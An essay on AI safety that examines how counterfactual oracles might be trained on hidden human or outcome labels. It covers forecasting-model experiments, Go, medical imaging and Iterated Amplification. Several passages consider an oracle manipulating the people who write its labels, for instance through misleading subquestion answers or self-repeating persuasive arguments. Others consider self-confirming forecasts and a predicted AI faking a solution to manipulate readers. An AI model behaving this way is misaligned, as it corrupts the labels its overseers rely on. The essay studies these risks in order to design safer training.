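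Users lose all the oracles' answers at once in these episodes, but coordinating would probably be a greater burden on the owners. Competing companies would have to share enough information to recognize when their customers had asked the same question in different words, and trust one another to keep the answers hidden. A single owner who stayed out could spoil the labels for everyone else. The draw also cannot hide answers an oracle gave earlier to similar questions.

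For human labels, a sealed room provides much of the same protection as a shared draw, because the people inside cannot read any oracle's new answers. It fails when those answers have already changed the facts that the people inside must judge. For example, if other oracles published forecasts last night, the share price an analyst in the room receives this morning already reflects the market's reaction to them.

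## Would training on how events turned out remove the limit?

Operators who struggle to find unaided answerers could instead wait to see how events turn out. In a training episode, the oracle's answer would stay hidden as before, but the label would be an outcome label, such as the number of days the bridge repair took. Operators would no longer need to guard a room or ask people to work without a chatbot.

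Training on how events turned out removes the shared human error from the target. For the 100-day bridge repair, the oracle has zero error if it answers 100, but a squared error of 100 if it repeats the analysts' average of 110. A better model of the world now lowers the oracle's loss, so human ability no longer sets the capability ceiling on questions of this kind.

Chance and missing information would still limit the accuracy of an oracle trained on how events turned out. If an event has a 70% probability given everything anyone could know, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for politics or business.

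### Why the forecast still has to stay hidden

Outcome labels do not prevent self-confirming predictions. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of closing next winter if nobody reads the oracle's forecast, but a forecast of 100% would make the council close it at once. If the operators scored forecasts that the council had read, training would favour a forecast of 100%. Withholding the oracle's answers during training removes this reward, as it does with human labels.

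As with the fictional companies, the forecast then describes a world in which nobody acted on it. Suppose the council reads the 30%, strengthens the bridge and cuts the risk to 5%. Over many such bridges, only 5% of those with a forecast of 30% would close, and the oracle would look badly calibrated to a critic who compared forecasts with results. Yet the council needed the 30% to decide whether the work was worth paying for. It can't learn from the forecast how much the work will help, because that is a separate question with its own label.

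Withholding the oracle's answer is a bigger problem with outcome labels than with human ones. With human labels, the operators could in principle release the oracle's answer as soon as the team files its own. With outcome labels, they have to wait until the winter is over, so in a training episode the council never gets the warning in time. Disasters are also too rare to supply many labels. If the operators withhold one answer in 100,000 and one bridge in 10,000 collapses, they will record one collapse per billion questions. They also can't isolate the event from other forecasts, as they could isolate the human answerers. If another company's oracle publishes its own forecast for the bridge, the council may act on it.

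Developers can avoid much of this by training on past events. If an event was over before the oracle received the question, no answer can change it, so Armstrong's independence condition holds without any secrecy. A language model's training text contains little about events that happened after its developers stopped collecting it, so they can ask the model about later events whose results they already know. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

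Answers to questions about past events are hard to keep out of the prompt. A news article with the wrong date can reveal the result, so Turtel and colleagues had another model check the headlines for the test questions and dropped any question with a leak. They also trained on each question only once, in order of date, because a model that sees a question again after learning the result reproduces it from memory. Training on past questions also lacks the protection of choosing training questions at random from live ones, since the oracle may behave differently on questions that look current. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on a live stream of questions about future events. Such a system needs to hide its training answers once people start relying on its forecasts.

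### Biased answers and noisy outcomes

Outcomes have no bias, but a single one carries little information. Take a group of similar questions, each about an event with a true probability of 0.7. An outcome label is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Such labels average 0.7, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose that unaided human forecasts average 0.75, a bias of 0.05, and have a variance of only 0.01. If the oracle estimates the probability by averaging N labels of one kind, its expected squared error is

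- 0.21/N with outcome labels
- 0.05² + 0.01/N with human labels.

The two are equal when 0.20/N = 0.0025, which gives N = 80.

| Questions in the group | Error with outcome labels | Error with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0025 |

With ten questions, training on human labels gives a sixth of the error that training on outcomes does. Beyond 80 questions, training on outcomes gives less error. Adding more human labels hardly helps by then, because almost all of the remaining error from training on them is bias.

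The crossing point depends heavily on how biased people are. It falls to 20 questions if the bias is 0.10 and rises to 2,000 if the bias is 0.01, so training on outcomes helps least where people already judge well. It also rises with the complexity of what the oracle has to learn, reaching about 800 questions for a formula with ten coefficients instead of a single average. But outcome labels are cheap, since looking up a result takes minutes, whereas a day of supervised human work costs over a thousand dollars at the rates METR once paid.

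The calculation assumes that the events are independent. The profits of a thousand companies in the same year are not independent, because a recession hits them all. If the outcomes have a correlation of r, the error of their average approaches 0.21r instead of zero. A correlation of 0.05 leaves an error of 0.0105, about four times the limit for human labels, no matter how many companies the operators include. To reduce the error further, they would need outcomes from other years.

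Operators can use both kinds of label. At 80 questions, averaging the two estimates gives an error of 0.0013, half that of either alone, if the human errors are unrelated to the luck in the outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model on a mixture to predict whether company takeovers will go through. According to the paper, training on results alone produces overconfident and brittle forecasts, especially when a deal is far from completion, so the target also includes a probability implied by market prices. A parameter that governs the market's influence starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears its end.

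Other developers disagree about which label to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from the prices of heavily traded prediction markets than from final results, and attributes the weak performance of an earlier model trained on results mainly to their randomness. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that a market price is a good estimate of an event's probability, but adds that it will be hard for a model trained only on prices to surpass the market. Both can be right, because the low noise of prices matters more when there are few training questions, and the market's bias becomes the limit once there are enough.

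A market price is mostly a pooled human judgment, so using it as a training target brings back the errors that people share. It also isn't an unaided answer, because traders see one another's bets and can consult any AI system.

### Questions with no usable outcome

Many questions never get an outcome label. Nobody will observe whether a war would have broken out under a different president, and no later event will settle whether a law is fair. Other labels arrive too late to be useful for training. A prediction of a bridge's condition in 40 years can't be scored until then, so operators would have to train the oracle on short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over. According to Hindustan Times, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British company Mantic, thinks that human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone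 to have tested this rigorously.

Using only questions that have already resolved can also introduce bias. Suppose operators ask about 100 events that might happen within five years, and 30 of them will, spread evenly over the period. After one year, six questions have resolved, all as "yes", and the other 94 remain open. An oracle trained on those six would learn that such events always happen. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

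Advice raises a harder problem, because outcomes show only what followed the choice people made. Suppose an ordinary bridge repair takes 100 days, while a troubled one takes 140 days, or 120 if the crew also works at night. If managers order night work only for troubled repairs, the records will show that repairs with night work take 120 days and repairs without it take 100. An oracle trained on these records will correctly predict that a repair with night work will take longer. A manager who reads this as advice will cancel night work, even though it saves 20 days on each troubled repair.

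The operators could find the true effect by randomly choosing which troubled repairs get night work and using the results as labels. This is feasible for shifts but much less so for elections or wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists conditional and causal forecasts among the unsolved problems of AI forecasting, even though AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. About a year before the article, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than top human forecasters on these questions.

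Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to score advice about which research project to fund. The operators fund the oracle's choice along with a random project from the same list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. But somebody has to read the answer and act on it, so the operators lose the protection of withholding it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this scoring method for a different design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe.

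An outcome also scores only the forecast, not the quality of the explanation. When Turtel and colleagues trained models on outcomes without further safeguards, some began to produce ungrammatical fragments or switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence. Their forecasts could still score well. To stop this, the researchers had to add penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which came from an automatic judge of the writing, not from events.

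An oracle could train on outcomes where they exist and on human answers elsewhere. It would learn from finished repairs that engineers are too pessimistic by 10%. But on questions that never resolve, the only labels would still be the engineers' answers, and training would penalize the oracle for correcting them. It might correct them anyway, depending on how it generalized. Any attempt to train honesty on easy questions has the same uncertainty.

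### Go moves and knee pain

The board game Go allows a clear comparison between copying people and learning from results. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict strong players' moves from the records of an online Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

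The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, so predicting human moves well was a different skill from playing well. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The chess models described earlier could outplay weak players by removing their scattered blunders, but AlphaGo Zero could learn moves that the network trained on human games would have been penalized for predicting.

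The two networks differed in more than their labels. At each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Its network learned to predict the move this search preferred as well as the winner of the game, so much of its training signal came from search. AlphaGo Zero could also create as many new games as its computers allowed, while the network trained on human games had a fixed set of records. That network learned the winners of those games as well as the moves, so it too had some outcome labels.

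Go also makes outcomes unusually easy to get. The rules determine the winner exactly, a game takes little time, and a program's moves affect nothing beyond the board. AlphaGo Zero influenced its own labels in every game without doing harm. An oracle that answers questions about companies has no simulator of the economy, and influence over its labels is the danger its operators want to remove.

Medicine provides a comparison outside games. Doctors commonly grade the damage from knee arthritis by X-ray, on a five-point scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which might suggest that the extra pain comes from something other than the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on X-rays labelled with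 the patient's own report of pain instead of the radiologist's grade.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. So the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. A network that perfectly reproduced those grades would have left it out too, even if its developers had averaged many radiologists' grades, because the radiologists all used the same scale.

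The two labels measure different things, though. A radiologist rates visible damage, while a patient reports how much the knee hurts, so the result does not show that radiologists graded badly by their own standard. The network could also give finer scores than a five-point scale allows. Pierson and colleagues attributed the reduction in the unexplained gap partly to the racial and economic diversity of the patients in the training data, so pain reports from a less diverse group would have helped less. A pain report is also a person's statement, which makes it less independent than a fact such as who won a game. It can serve as an outcome here because patients know their own pain and do not see the network's prediction.

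### Language models trained on forecasting results

Forecasting is the closest test for an oracle, since the questions are about the world and the results arrive later. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to state the probability of an event. If the model gave probability p and the result was y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), its reward was −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score. On average, this reward is highest when p is the true probability.

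The training method nearly spoiled this property. In a common technique called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer is scored by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model gives two answers, 0.9 and 1. The reward for answering 1 is 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. Over many such questions, 0.9 gets the higher average reward, because 0.9 × 0.01 is less than 0.1 × 0.19.

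Dividing by the standard deviation hides the difference in size. With two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the answer of 1 is rewarded 90% of the time, and training pushes the model toward certainty. In the experiment, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, the share fell to 7.9%. Training on outcomes removes human bias from the target, but an unsuitable training rule can introduce a new bias.

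They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |
| Model trained on about 100,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Model trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| The same model before training | 0.215 |

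Training on outcomes clearly helped, but outcome labels do not account for all of the improvement from 0.215 to 0.190. Most of the gain came from the 10,000 real questions, and the rest came from extra questions generated by another system and from combining seven forecasts. Turtel and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on human forecasts, so the experiment cannot show whether outcomes or human forecasts are better training labels.

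The market was still well ahead of the model, even though human ability doesn't limit a model trained this way. Traders could draw on far more than a few headlines. But the model had still learned something that market prices didn't reflect. In a simulation with one-share bets on every question, it would have made $52 on an outlay of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where traders were most unsure. Where traders were confident, the model's bets did no better than chance.

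Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a larger experiment, in which Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, on the results of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Mantic then tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Always saying 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecast of 70% earns 48.5 points if the event happens and loses 73.7 if it does not. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model Mantic tested.

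Information mattered at least as much as training. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points from training and never reached the untrained model's score with them. In both experiments the developers fixed the background material in advance. As *FutureWorld* points out about Turtel and colleagues' model, training of this kind cannot improve how a system looks for information.

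The trained model also made different errors from the other models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining the two helped little. Training on outcomes may therefore produce some of the independent errors that make averaging useful, though Mantic was reporting a single test of its own product.

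Both experiments used yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) extends the method to questions where the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a name. Its reward combines correctness with a version of the Brier score, so the model also has to give its confidence. The extension makes outcome labels usable for more of the questions people might ask an oracle, as long as an event eventually settles them.

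### What lies behind the tournament results

AI systems have since caught up with very good human forecasters, but mostly by other means. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, though the margins of error overlap.

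The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the news behind the move deserves no reaction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the underlying weakness in such tests, which is that a system can copy the current market price if it finds it, and will then look as good as the human crowd without any skill of its own.

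Cassi's high rank is not evidence that training on outcomes helps, because the institute's description of its system mentions no such training. According to the institute, the system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and has several models make forecasts, which another language model combines. Another company, Torchcast, had three entries at the top of a preliminary table. It says it uses some models it trained itself alongside commercial ones, but the institute does not report what Torchcast trained them on.

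On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times gives no details of any training, but that budget could not have paid for building a large model. The newspaper describes AI forecasters of this kind as built on general language models, without special training on the questions they predict. Mantic similarly says that its system, which beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Cup, used a model that the company had not trained for forecasting.

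The Cup is an open contest, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a separate series of tournaments between a team of the ten best AI systems and ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides so that the systems cannot copy them. The AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 that summer, far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The spring winner ran several searches in parallel and passed the results to existing commercial models. This description comes from the system's developer, and Metaculus warns that it does not establish why the system won.

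Faster and broader research is a plausible explanation. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. Even with the same documents, an oracle trained on unaided human answers would still have to predict what a person without them would say.

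Outcomes do influence these systems, though less directly than in training. Developers can take a snapshot of the information available on some past date, ask their system about events that have since happened, and change its instructions or sources until its forecasts improve. This process selects the whole system for accuracy against the facts, even if nobody adjusts the language model inside it. Hindustan Times notes that humans can't retry a question this way because they can't forget what happened.

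## Can the human answerers be strengthened without letting the oracle influence them?

When no later event will settle a question, operators can still raise the oracle's capability ceiling by getting better answers from people. They can hire better experts, give them more time, form teams, supply software or split questions into parts. None of this lets the oracle influence the labels as long as people do all the thinking, but it soon becomes expensive. Help from AI is cheaper, but it can let the oracle influence the labels again.

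### Experts, time, teams and software

A team can correct errors that would remain after averaging its members' separate answers. If Ann and Ben, the engineers with different experience of bridges, compare what they have seen, both can work out that the repair of a new bridge in summer will finish four days late. Training then rewards the oracle for giving that answer. But if they share only their original estimates, four days early and two days early, they will probably settle on about three days early.

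Ordinary software can remove shared error too. Engineers with a spreadsheet and the records of past repairs can discover that their profession's estimates are too high, and correct them. The spreadsheet follows fixed rules that don't depend on the oracle, so the answer is still unaided. The records need more care because the oracle's past answers may have shaped them, for example if its forecasts set the deadlines for last year's repairs and the crews worked to those deadlines.

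Giving the answerers more time also helps. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* notes that people make fewer errors when they can think longer about each decision. Another version of the essay, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, suggests that even a whole democracy could act as the supervisor, because its judgment can come long after the machine has acted. But more time also allows more outside influence. Operators can guard a room for a day, but people who work on a question for a year will go home, read the news and talk to users of the oracle.

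Better experts make smaller errors, although they may still have the misconceptions of their profession. They are also scarce, and those who know a subject best may be among the oracle's most regular readers. The oracle's earlier answers could then influence these experts' unaided answers more than they would influence those of less expert people.

### What strong answers cost

Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a day and the operators choose 1% of them for training. The operators then need 100 labels a day. The table is based on an assumed eight-hour working day and pay of $150 an hour, which METR once offered software developers.

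| Who writes each label | Hours per label | Hours per day | Full-time staff | Pay per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for an hour | 1 | 100 | 13 | $1.50 |
| One person for a 40-hour week | 40 | 4,000 | 500 | $60 |
| Ten people for a 40-hour week | 400 | 40,000 | 5,000 | $600 |

At Christiano's suggested rate of one label per 100,000 questions, the ten-person team would write one answer every ten days. That takes the equivalent of five full-time staff and costs 60 cents per question. Operators can afford strong answerers if they consult them rarely enough, but the oracle then learns slowly.

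For example, suppose the operators can pay for 100 hours of work a day, 250 days a year. People who spend an hour estimating how long a bridge repair will take overestimate by 10 days on average, and the ten-person teams overestimate by only 4. Both kinds of answer have a standard deviation of 30 days, and the oracle fits a formula with ten coefficients. Its squared error is roughly 100 + 9,000/N after N one-hour labels, or 16 + 9,000/N after N team labels.

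| Time | One-hour labels | Error | Team labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25,000 | 100 | 62 | 160 |
| 2 years | 50,000 | 100 | 125 | 88 |
| 10 years | 250,000 | 100 | 625 | 30 |

The teams' higher ceiling makes no difference until well into the second year. Training on a mixture of one-hour and team answers could be much faster. If one-hour answers always exceed team answers by 6 days, the oracle can learn the pattern from thousands of one-hour answers and use the team answers only to estimate the gap. Sixty-two team answers would bring its error down to about 31. This works less well if the gap varies from question to question.

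Rare labels also delay the discovery of faults. If the oracle starts to fail on 1% of questions, 100 labels a day will cover about one failure a day, but one team label every four days will cover one failure every 400 days on average.

If operators labelled only the questions that one person can answer in an hour, they would lose the main benefit of random selection, which is the assurance that good behaviour in training carries over to use. Training would never correct the oracle's answers to hard questions, which are the ones people most need help with, and operators couldn't tell from a perfect record on easy questions how the oracle handles hard ones.

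Labelling a few of the hard questions is better than labelling none. Suppose 9,000 of the daily questions take one person an hour each and the other 1,000 need the ten-person team. Labelling 1% of each kind takes 4,090 hours a day. If the operators label only 0.1% of the hard ones, the total falls to 490 hours. They can count each hard label ten times in training to keep the two kinds in balance, although the oracle will still learn the hard ones more slowly.

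### Splitting a question among people or copies

People can answer a question that is too large for any one of them by splitting it up. Suppose a person can spend an hour on a question and use the answers to five subquestions. If five colleagues each spend an hour on one subquestion, the final answer draws on six hours of work. If each colleague also has five helpers, it draws on 31 hours, and one more layer makes it 156. A group could therefore assess a hundred-page design even if each member saw only a few pages. The answer is still unaided by the oracle, but every label takes 156 hours of work, and some problems may depend on an insight that nobody can reach from a single part.

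*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called Iterated Amplification, which uses copies of the system being trained as the helpers.

1. At first the system's answers are useless, so a person answers simple questions alone and the system learns to copy those answers.
2. For a harder question, the person asks copies of the system several simpler subquestions and combines their replies.
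3. The system learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person now has better helpers and can answer still harder questions.

In the example, each label now takes one hour of human work, but the system's answer substitutes for 156 hours of work after four rounds and about 2.4 million after ten. The system only learns to match a person's answers, but it can exceed what one person could do alone because those answers improve whenever the system does.

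This assumes that people can divide hard questions into easier ones and make few mistakes in the process. If each of the 156 pieces of work had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake made the final answer wrong, that answer would be right only 21% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points. The system learned the tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. The experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable and efficient. But a hand-written program divided the questions in place of a person, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can divide real questions this way.

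Amplification breaks the rule that answerers must not see the oracle's output, because the person reads answers from copies of the oracle before writing the label. A commenter under Armstrong's contest for oracle questions described how the oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that argument. A person who was convinced would write it down as the label, and the oracle would score perfectly.

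### May the oracle answer subquestions during a training episode?

The comment came in a discussion under *Contest*, the post in which Armstrong offered the prizes. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a form of amplification for the counterfactual oracle. In a training episode, the oracle's main answer stays hidden, but the person who writes the label can ask the oracle subquestions. A separate random draw for each subquestion determines whether the oracle's answer to it is also hidden, in which case a person answers instead.

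Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answer to a subquestion to make the main answer easier to predict. Suppose an engineer estimating how long a repair will take asks the oracle what usually delays such repairs. If the reply is accurate, her estimate could be anywhere from 80 to 140 days, but if it misleads her by naming a familiar problem, she always writes 120. An oracle that has already predicted 120 for the main question would score better by misleading her.

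Christiano replied that the operators score each answer separately. The oracle's answer to a subquestion is scored only on how well it matches what a person would have said, so misleading the engineer would not raise that score. If the oracle optimized its total score across questions, it would be dangerous even without subquestions, because it could answer one question in a way that made the next one easier.

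Dai thought this objection was reasonable but still saw a difference. A manipulative answer can change which questions come later in a sequence, but not how well the oracle does on any given question. If one question is part of another, however, its answer can change the label of the larger question. Christiano was not persuaded that the distinction mattered. He preferred to ask what kind of system the training procedure would select, and thought arguments about a system's incentives were too speculative. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that Armstrong gave Christiano $50 for the critique.

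Separate scoring removes the direct reward for misleading the engineer. When the training algorithm adjusts the main answer, it treats her label as fixed and gives the subquestion's answer no credit for influencing that label. But this doesn't rule out the self-repeating argument. Every copy of that argument matches its label, so training would have no error to correct if the oracle ever arrived at it.

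Hubinger suggested scoring the oracle only when its answers to all the subquestions are hidden too, so that no label depends on its output. He acknowledged that this would rarely happen. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, the answers to five subquestions will all be hidden once in 10 billion times. He proposed raising the chance of hiding an answer with each further subquestion, but Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer the whole tree of questions themselves. In the example, that takes 156 hours, and adding layers soon makes it impossible. Dai didn't see how splitting the question improved on having the oracle predict what people would write after simply thinking for a while.

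Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) write in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that amplification should in theory settle on only one stable set of answers if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the question it came from. In practice, people may not divide questions this way, and early versions of the system could then determine which of several stable sets it reaches.

### A separate machine for the answerers to consult

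The answerers could instead consult an AI tool unconnected to the oracle. The total ban on AI help excludes such tools, but the labelling rule in Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* would allow them.

Dai suggested a version of this to Michael Cohen, who had proposed a system that imitates a household of people. Systems that imitate people may have a worse model of the world than other AI systems, so Dai proposed giving the imitated people a general predictor that they could query to test possible actions before choosing one. Cohen agreed, and said the household could contain another computer running a prediction program "trained on other things".

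A predictor trained on outcomes could help people answer questions that have no outcome label. One trained on finished repairs, for example, can forecast that a job will take 100 days, not 110. An engineer can use that forecast when deciding whether a town should repair its bridge or replace it, a question that no later event will settle. An oracle that learned to match her answers would have to predict both the predictor's forecast and her judgment of it, and its ceiling would be what she and the predictor achieve together.

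The risk then depends on what the tool was trained on. A predictor trained on the oracle's published answers could let them influence the labels. The operators could prevent this by finishing the tool before the oracle gives its first answer and never updating it, but the tool would gradually go out of date. The tool could also mislead the engineer even without the oracle's influence, because if its developers trained it on users' ratings, it might have learned to be convincing. The oracle would then learn to reproduce answers from people the tool had persuaded.

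### Asking about a team that never meets

Operators could avoid the staffing costs by asking the oracle what a hundred engineers would say after a year's work, without assembling them. But then there would be nothing to score the oracle against, and its answer would depend on how it extrapolates from shorter work by smaller groups. Armstrong's *Contest* also contains a year-long question, but the operators commit to choosing two research teams at random, funding them for a year and comparing their results if nobody reads the oracle's answer. The comparison gives them a real label for scoring the oracle.

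Christiano considered a similar step in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. A good enough predictor might be able to determine what Bob would advise if he had been trained as a supervisor, even though he hadn't been. But for the rest of the essay, Christiano assumed that people must actually be consulted now and then.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why such a question might get a better answer than any in the training data. They see no reason to expect a system trained purely to imitate people to exceed the people it imitates. A system that predicts the world could describe the work of people more capable than any it has seen, if it expects such people to exist under the conditions it is given. The limit would be what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. An oracle that knew only its own labels would be an imitator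 in this sense, so it would also need broad knowledge of the world. (The next section considers whether a machine can imitate long human learning.)

An accurate prediction may also be disappointing. If a hundred engineers would probably fail at a task, an accurate oracle should describe their failure. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which was a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organization, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution.

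Asking the oracle for the report of a team that succeeded creates a different danger. Suppose the oracle assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will solve a problem within a year, and a 1 in 100 chance that a powerful AI system secretly exists and would publish a supposed solution to manipulate readers. If a solution appears, the AI system is ten times as likely as people to have written it. The oracle may then predict a manipulative text, although nobody rewarded it for manipulation. If people had a 1 in 10 chance of success, they would instead be ten times as likely as the AI system to have written the solution.

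Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess, where an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990 but from a machine by 2022. To avoid asking for more than the model can deliver, they recommend making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the answers no longer improve. But someone has to judge whether the answers have improved, and a reader who can't check them may mistake a more persuasive answer for a better one.

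The imagined team must also work without AI, which a hundred engineers are unlikely to do for a year. A real commitment to ignore the oracle after a random draw makes the oracle's silence less surprising, but other AI systems could still influence the team. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems. They suggest describing events that would have held AI back, such as a disaster that destroyed chip factories. The lower the probability the oracle assigns to such an event, the more it will assign to the possibility that an AI system faked the evidence.

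Splitting the year's work into many short, separate projects would make each request more plausible. But the operators couldn't give one project's predicted results to the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is suspicious. And if each prediction had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of describing an AI system's output, a thousand predictions would include one such answer on average.

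Operators could test how well the oracle extrapolates before relying on it. Christiano suggests checking whether a machine or a person is better at predicting the result of long deliberation. Operators could train the oracle on answers that took an hour, a day or a week, ask it to predict what ten people would say after a month, and compare its prediction with the answer of a real team. One test would take about 1,600 person-hours and cost $240,000 at METR's earlier rate. Accurate predictions for a month would make predictions for a year more credible, but only a team that worked for a year could confirm them.

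## Could such an oracle compete with AI trained without the restriction?

Users care about the speed, cost and volume of an oracle's answers as well as their quality. An oracle trained on unaided human answers could easily be faster, cheaper and more numerous than the people it learned from. But AI systems trained in other ways can also run fast and in many copies, so these advantages over people wouldn't give the oracle an edge over those systems.

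### When numbers make up for ability

Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to assess a bridge design, and the oracle predicts her assessment in one minute. In eight hours the oracle can assess 480 designs, and a thousand copies can assess 480,000. None of these assessments is better than hers, and if she always overlooks a certain kind of fault, the oracle misses it in every design.

Running many copies of an oracle on one question doesn't help if they all report the mean human answer, because they all report the same thing. It can help if they sample their answers and a program can check the results. Suppose one engineer in a hundred would find a design that passes a reliable simulation. A sampling oracle also succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so 500 attempts include at least one success 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A rival that succeeds in half of its attempts needs only seven to have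 about the same chance of success, so the oracle can match it by making roughly 70 times as many attempts. If no engineer would ever find a working design, though, a perfect oracle wouldn't find one in any number of attempts.

### A household of imitations

Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) asks whether imitations of people, running in very large numbers and much faster than people think, could stop anyone from building dangerous superhuman AI. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, pictures and recordings, and log what they type. A learning program would then infer the pattern in their typing and continue it. Cohen imagined such imitations writing code, monitoring computers, making money and managing one another. They would do far more than an oracle, but they too would learn only from what people do.

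Wei Dai objected in the comments that an accurate imitation of people would be harder to build than a generally capable AI, because far fewer possible systems resemble people closely enough to be as safe as they are. Dai expected developers to reach general AI by applying a crude learning method to a lot of data, and the resulting system would then learn about people efficiently by itself. Developers of an imitation would need much more data about people, because they would have to apply the crude method to people directly.

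Cohen thought that acting in the world and imitating a household were about equally hard. A system that acts has to model the world, including its people, and must also spend time planning. An imitator has to model the household, including the household's understanding of the world. Cohen also argued that if crude training can produce an efficient agent, it can produce an efficient predictor, which would learn from human data just as quickly.

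Dai also objected that imitation wastes effort on human quirks. A system with a task to do needs to model people only as closely as the task requires, while an imitator has to predict people's habitual mistakes and the memories that a picture happens to bring back, whether or not these matter. Dai suspected that this was why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had. Cohen replied that those systems can model their opponents with little extra effort, by assuming that the opponents play as they do. He expected an imitation's remaining errors to concern quirks more than substance, since the task and the usual human approach to it determine most of what a person does.

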